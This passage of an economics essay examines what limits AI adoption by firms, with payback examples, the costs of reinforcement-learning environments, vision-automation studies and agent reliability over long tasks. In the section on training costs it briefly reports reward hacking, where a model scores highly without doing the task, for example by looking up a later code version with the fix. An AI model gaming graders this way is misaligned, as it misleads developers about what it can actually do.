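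The comparison with hiring works well for a system that could do a whole job, including learning the parts that nobody wrote down, but less well for one that does half of a job. A software company that suddenly hired hundreds of fast junior programmers would also run short of people to review their code. Patel could reply that reviewing is part of the job, so a shortage of reviewers means the system still lacks an ability. That is fair for most bottlenecks inside a firm, but not for legal ones. A foreign-trained doctor usually has to requalify before practising, however good they are, and a model that matched the doctor would face similar rules.

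### Cheaper models and better models

The two sides make different predictions about what happens if price and quality change separately.

| Change | If reorganisation is the limit | If ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Models get cheaper but no better | Firms that have already rebuilt their work use more, while the rest carry on at their own pace | Existing uses grow, but people keep the jobs that models couldn't do before |
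| Models get better but no cheaper | Firms try the new models quickly, but earnings rise years later, and first in new firms | Firms buy quickly once a model can do a whole job, even at a high price, and earnings follow soon after |

Neither side expects a price cut alone to do much for a firm that hasn't reorganised. Suppose redesigning a department takes $1 million of staff time, after which AI costs $100,000 a year and saves $400,000 a year in wages. The project would pay for itself in 3.3 years. If AI became ten times cheaper, the payback period would fall to 2.6 years. If a better model instead doubled the wage savings at the original price, the payback period would fall to 1.4 years. Cheaper AI has the smaller effect because AI is a small part of the total cost and the redesign costs the same as before.

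Ramp's figures for October 2026 are a rough test of the first row. The average price per token fell 21% in a month, perhaps partly because customers switched to cheaper models. Spending on AI rose 1.65% in the same month, so if the average price applied to all of that spending, customers bought nearly 30% more tokens. The median firm spent only 93 cents more per employee than in September, and Ramp sees little growth outside technology, finance and technical services. The cheaper tokens mostly seem to have gone to firms that already used a lot of them, as both sides would predict.

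Programming offers some evidence on the second row. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The effect on their commits fell over the following months and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If the gains had come from learning to use the tool, they should have built up steadily. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no later rise. The researchers therefore attribute the rise to better models rather than practice, though the test is imperfect because Anthropic also cut the price of Opus with that release.

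He and colleagues found gains that grew with use, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because the models improved over the same months. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

In programming, then, AI's ability seems to determine how much firms use it, while the human stages that follow determine how much they benefit from it. Each side is right about one of the four meanings of adoption. Patel's larger claim, that firms would immediately hire a system able to do a whole job, is untested because no such system exists.

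### Finding the limit in a given trade

A trade can face several obstacles to adoption at once, but removing one helps little if a more limiting one remains. These checks help to find the most limiting one.

1. Compare the cost of a finished task with what a person would cost, including failed attempts and checking. If AI already costs a tenth as much and firms still don't use it, another price cut is unlikely to change their minds. Price matters more where firms ration AI or choose weaker models to save money. Only there is it safe to build a forecast mainly on a price elasticity.

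2. Give a model and a competent outside contractor the same batch of real work and the same documents. If the contractor succeeds and the model fails, the model lacks ability. If both fail, the work depends on knowledge that only employees have, so the firm must write it down or wait for models that learn on the job. The batch should be large enough to reveal rare but costly mistakes, since an agent also has to be reliable.

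3. Follow the work beyond the step that AI speeds up. Count how much arrives at each later step and how long it waits there. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of completed pull requests gave no sign of the strain on reviewers.

4. Find out whether a law, an insurer or a customer requires a person to do the work or approve it. If an equally skilled person without a licence couldn't do it either, neither a cheaper nor a better model will help until the rule changes.

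5. Compare new firms with established ones. They can buy the same models at the same prices, so if new firms use AI far more, old systems and habits are probably holding the others back. If neither group uses it much, ability or regulation is the likelier cause.

6. Check whether customers want more of the product. If they don't, firms can still gain by doing the same work with fewer people, but total output will hardly rise.

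Suppose an insurer pays $20 in staff time to assess a claim, and a model can do it for $1. In a trial, the model assesses 94 of 100 claims correctly and an outside contractor 95, so neither price nor ability is the main problem. But a manager must approve every claim, and the average wait for approval has grown from two days to nine. Halving the model's price would save 50 cents a claim but leave the wait unchanged. If the regulator allows it, letting staff approve small claims without a manager would shorten the wait immediately.

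## Whether cheaper training of decision-making models would speed adoption

Training is only one of the costs of putting a decision-making model to work. The model also needs a training environment, a connection to the firm's software and someone to check its work. Cheaper training speeds adoption directly if training makes up a large part of the total cost. It can also help indirectly if the developer spends the savings on more training and the model then makes fewer mistakes.

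### Kinds of decision-making model

Game-playing systems usually learn by trial and error. The program tries actions, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high scores. DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari video games this way, with a separate training run for each. AlphaStar, a champion-level system that plays only StarCraft II, combined trial and error with imitation.

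A model can also learn from records of decisions made by people or other programs. Decision Transformer (2021) treats each record as a sequence of situations, actions and the rewards still to come. When the user specifies a high reward, the model generates actions like those that led to such rewards in the records. DeepMind's Gato (2022) learned mostly from recordings to perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. This training needs no trial runs, so it suits a firm with years of good records, but the model learns little about actions that nobody tried.

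Many business decisions start from a table, such as a list of customers showing who cancelled. TabPFN is a model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. When a firm gives it a new table, it predicts the missing entries within seconds, without further training. It only predicts, so the firm still has to decide what to do about a customer who will probably cancel.

Language-model agents learn from tasks whose results a program can check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks for Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026. They describe an environment as the place where the model acts, such as a copy of a travel website. A task consists of an instruction, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and a grader that checks the answer.

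### What practice costs

In pre-training, a language model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and get a single pass or fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, that result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.14 bits when p is 2%, because a failure is then no surprise. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, puts the information per FLOP at less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides.

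Developers look for tasks that a model sometimes passes, because the compute is wasted if every attempt fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128.

Environments also cost money. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to create. They also cite Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical environment with 300 tasks.

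| Cost | Cheapest environment | Expensive environment |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Creating 300 tasks | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Training compute | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Total if training takes a tenth of the compute | $152,000 | $972,000 |

A tenfold gain in training efficiency cuts the total cost by 81% with the cheapest environment but by only 40% with the expensive one. The 81% saving may not be real, because a model can waste most of its training if the cheap environment is a buggy website.

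The leading laboratories spend much more on compute than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. These figures are for different companies, and the $19 billion covers far more than reinforcement learning. But cheaper training would save such companies a lot of money.

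Cheaper training would not remove what several interviewees called the main bottleneck, which is making more tasks without lowering their quality. Managing the experts who write the tasks is harder than finding them. The graders also need many rounds of correction to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a programming environment, for instance, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Ten times as much training with a faulty grader gives the model more chances to learn to exploit the grader's flaws.

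### Learning from fewer trials

Trial runs are quick when a computer can simulate them. By 2019, DeepMind's MuZero could process 20 billion frames of an Atari game in 12 hours. A warehouse robot can't practise that fast, and its mistakes can break things, so the number of trials it needs can matter more than the amount of compute.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used training curves from published papers to track how many frames each method needed to reach a fixed score. The number of frames needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari games, depending on the score. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

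Dorner estimates that the number of trials needed to match DQN's score halved every 11 months, which is a factor of 2.1 a year. At that rate, a skill that once took 10,000 trials would take about 230 after five years. But sample efficiency on Atari barely improved in 2016, then improved quickly after researchers found a new family of methods. Some later gains came from retuning a 2017 method for short training runs, which suggests that researchers had not paid much attention to saving trials before.

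These results are now old and cover only games and simulations. Dorner also found that developers had been using more practice over time. The largest number of frames used per game rose from 200 million in 2015 to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to 48 years. (His paper gives the 2015 playing time as 38.6 hours, but it should be 38.6 days.) Developers have little reason to use fewer trials where simulation is cheap.

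Cheaper compute can sometimes reduce the number of trials a developer needs, because the developer can afford to use a larger network or train on the same experience several times. Cheaper training might therefore benefit a firm with few trials but plenty of compute, even though its trials cost as much as before.

### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Developers can spend an efficiency gain on more reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what this adds, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained language models mainly on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve:

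R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

An invented model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 processor-hours, would reach 45% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and 60%, to the nearest point, after a million. The first tenfold increase adds 12 points and the next adds fewer than 3. A cheaper way to run the same method therefore helps most when the model is far below its ceiling.

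A better method can raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, their estimate of the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Starting with a larger model also helps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the larger model in these experiments overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

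The curves are useful for planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the rest. They also found that the method that performs best in a small test can be worse in a large one. But they measured the pass rate mostly on new problems similar to those used in training, so the curve doesn't show how well the skill transfers to a firm's own work.

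#### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference compute, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The trend in the second chart is about half as steep, so he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

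This was still worthwhile for developers while reinforcement learning took very little compute, but extra training is no longer cheap once it takes as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were near that point. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would come mostly from longer and more expensive answers.

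Epoch AI replied that the evidence is thin, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that leave out most of the details. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope of reinforcement learning would reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to 100.

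Long answers may also become shorter over time. In Epoch AI's example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token of the newer model cost more. Distillation can lower the cost further.

Frontier scores have kept rising quickly since Ord wrote, so the strongest version of his forecast looks doubtful. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning. If his rule holds, making reinforcement learning ten times as efficient would let a model reach the same score with about a third as many tokens. Customers would save on every task, but by much less than a factor of ten.

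### Which vision tasks were worth automating

The most direct evidence on cost and adoption comes from computer vision. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They surveyed people who knew the work to find out how accurate a system would have to be. Then they estimated the cost of building one and compared it with the wages a firm would save over five years.

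Measured by pay, firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of these tasks. The study illustrates why with a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that the engineering for a typical system would cost $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year for maintenance.

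The engineering costs about $2.9 million over five years and saves the bakery about $65,000, both discounted at the study's rate of 5% a year. The system would make sense only if about 44 such bakeries shared it, even before counting the cost of data and of selling it to them.

Training compute is a very small part of the cost. By the study's formula, fine-tuning a model on 100,000 images takes about 12 cents of computing. That is probably too low, because image networks use the same parameters many times on each image, but even 100 times as much would be only $12. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if data and computing were free and the only cost was a small engineering team. The share of work worth automating rose to 49%, so about half was still cheaper for people to do.

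Sharing systems between firms helped far more. If one system could do each task for the whole country, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of the pay. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would come to share systems quickly, because suppliers would have to win over many separate firms, and the firms might refuse to share their data.

They also simulated steady declines in the cost of a whole system. If the cost fell 50% a year, work accounting for half of the pay would be worth automating by 2026. At 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. These scenarios assume that engineering and data get cheaper too, so an efficiency gain in training alone should not be put straight into them. If training is 5% of a system's cost, making training ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 4.5%.

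#### The 2026 successor

The 2024 study considered only systems that could replace a person at a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms as choosing how much of each task to automate. Because good accuracy is often cheap and near-perfect accuracy costs far more, a firm may profit more by settling for good accuracy and leaving the difficult cases to people.

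The table shows the share of pay for vision tasks that would be worth automating, depending on how widely firms share a system.

| Who shares the system | Share of pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 10.8% |
| Firms in the same industry group | 96.7% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

Firms would completely automate tasks that make up only 2.4 percentage points of the 10.8%. The two studies use different cost models, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. In both studies, sharing matters far more than any plausible fall in the cost of computing.

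Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers in 80 configurations to see how extra training affects the amount of human work replaced. They compared a small training set-up with a medium one that had 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and a model 20 times larger, and so used roughly 100 times the training compute. The share of human work replaced rose from 80% to 91% when the task was to tell two categories apart, and from 35% to 75% when it was to tell 500 apart. Cheaper training can therefore greatly increase the share of human work replaced on complex tasks, if the firm also has the data.

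Both studies describe systems adapted to one task. Many firms now rent a general model that can inspect a photograph without special training, and its training cost is already shared across the whole economy. The low firm-level figures are therefore a poor guide to adoption today. The engineering needed to fit a model into a particular workplace is harder to share, and firms would still need it even if the model were free.

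### Reliability over long tasks

An agent that makes many decisions in a row needs to be very reliable at each one. If it gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 74% of 30-step tasks but only 8% of 250-step tasks. To complete 80% of the longer tasks, it would have to make a mistake in only about 1 step in 1,100, instead of 1 in 100. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so they don't need to be quite that accurate.

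The same reasoning applies to time horizons. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute of human work in a task. If its 50% time horizon is h, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h. The 80% horizon is then about 0.32h and the 99% horizon about 0.0145h. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time and tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time.

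The measured gap can be even wider. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter. A constant risk of failure would make it only about 3 times shorter. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in kind, and the model failed at some short ones for reasons unrelated to their length.

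A forecaster who uses the 50% horizon to predict when adoption will happen will be too early for any work that needs higher reliability. If both horizons doubled every four months, an 80% horizon that began at one-eleventh of the 50% horizon would take about 14 months to reach the 50% horizon's starting length. Many firms need better than 80% reliability, and METR's tasks are less messy than most office work.

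Newer benchmarks test longer and messier work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has agents operate ordinary desktop software. Its 108 tasks take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most require information from at least two programs or services. A person typically needs about 1.6 hours to complete one. Shorter tests are becoming too easy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents have reached saturation on the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of phone use.

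*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports two kinds of OSWorld 2.0 scores that a forecaster should keep apart. Binary accuracy counts only fully completed tasks, while partial accuracy also gives credit for unfinished ones. An agent that does nine-tenths of every task correctly would score about 90% on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy. The partial score is the better guide to the agent's value if a person can easily find and finish the last tenth, but the binary score is better if the person has to go through everything to find the mistake. The software around the agent also matters when comparing results, because *LongHorizon-Harness* lets agents type commands as well as click, while most of the official comparison systems can only use the screen.

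The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Models released since then are much more capable.

### A payback calculation

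The figures in this example are invented. A large distributor wants an agent to place orders with its suppliers. Training the agent costs $1 million, building the training environments costs $2 million, and integrating it with the firm's software costs $3 million. The agent saves $7 million a year in staff time after running costs, but the people who check its orders cost $4 million a year. The net saving is therefore $3 million a year, which pays back the $6 million upfront cost in two years.

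| Change | Up-front cost | Net yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 million | $3 million | 2.0 years |
| Training is ten times cheaper | $5.1 million | $3 million | 1.7 years |
| Human checking is halved | $6.0 million | $5 million | 1.2 years |
| Both | $5.1 million | $5 million | 1.0 year |

A better model helps more than one that is cheaper to train, as in the earlier example of redesigning a department. Cutting the cost of checking by only 13% would shorten the payback period as much as the cheaper training does.

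The distributor might do better to keep spending $1 million and get ten times as much training. This is worth more than saving $900,000 if it makes the agent reliable enough to cut checking by more than 13%, which is less likely if the agent is already close to the best performance more training can achieve. Checking also doesn't fall in proportion to mistakes. If 5% of orders are wrong and nobody knows which, people may still have to check all of them. The firm saves a lot when the agent can flag orders that are likely to be wrong, or when mistakes are so rare that people can check only a sample.

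### When training cost decides

Making training ten times cheaper removes 90% of its cost, so the payback period falls by 90% of training's share of the up-front cost. In the distributor's case, training is one-sixth of the up-front cost, so the period falls by 15%. For the period to halve, training would have to make up at least 56% of the up-front cost.

Cheaper training can speed adoption when a supplier trains a separate model for each small customer. Suppose a software company sells scheduling agents to 500 small factories. It spends $5 million on shared environments and software, or $10,000 per factory. Connecting each factory costs another $5,000. Because the factories have different machines, each needs its own model, which costs $60,000 to train. If the agent saves each factory $15,000 a year, recovering the total of $75,000 takes five years, and few small firms would wait that long.

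If training is ten times cheaper, the cost per factory falls from $75,000 to $21,000 and the payback period falls from five years to 1.4. The project becomes attractive to most of the 500 factories, when almost none would have bought it before, even though the agent is no more reliable.

Cheaper training matters more when models need frequent retraining. If the factories change their products every year and must fully retrain each model, the original $60,000 training cost is four times the yearly saving, so the project never pays for itself. At $6,000 a year, a factory keeps $9,000 of its yearly saving and recovers the up-front cost in 2.3 years. A bank whose fraud model goes out of date every month could benefit similarly if it can get new data and test the model quickly enough.

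The supplier should also ask whether it needs a separate model for each customer. If a general model could schedule each factory after reading a description of its machines, the cost per customer would be $15,000 and the payback period one year. TabPFN already makes predictions from tables this way. For these factories, a model that needed no individual training would increase adoption more than a tenfold fall in training costs, as long as its schedules were equally good.
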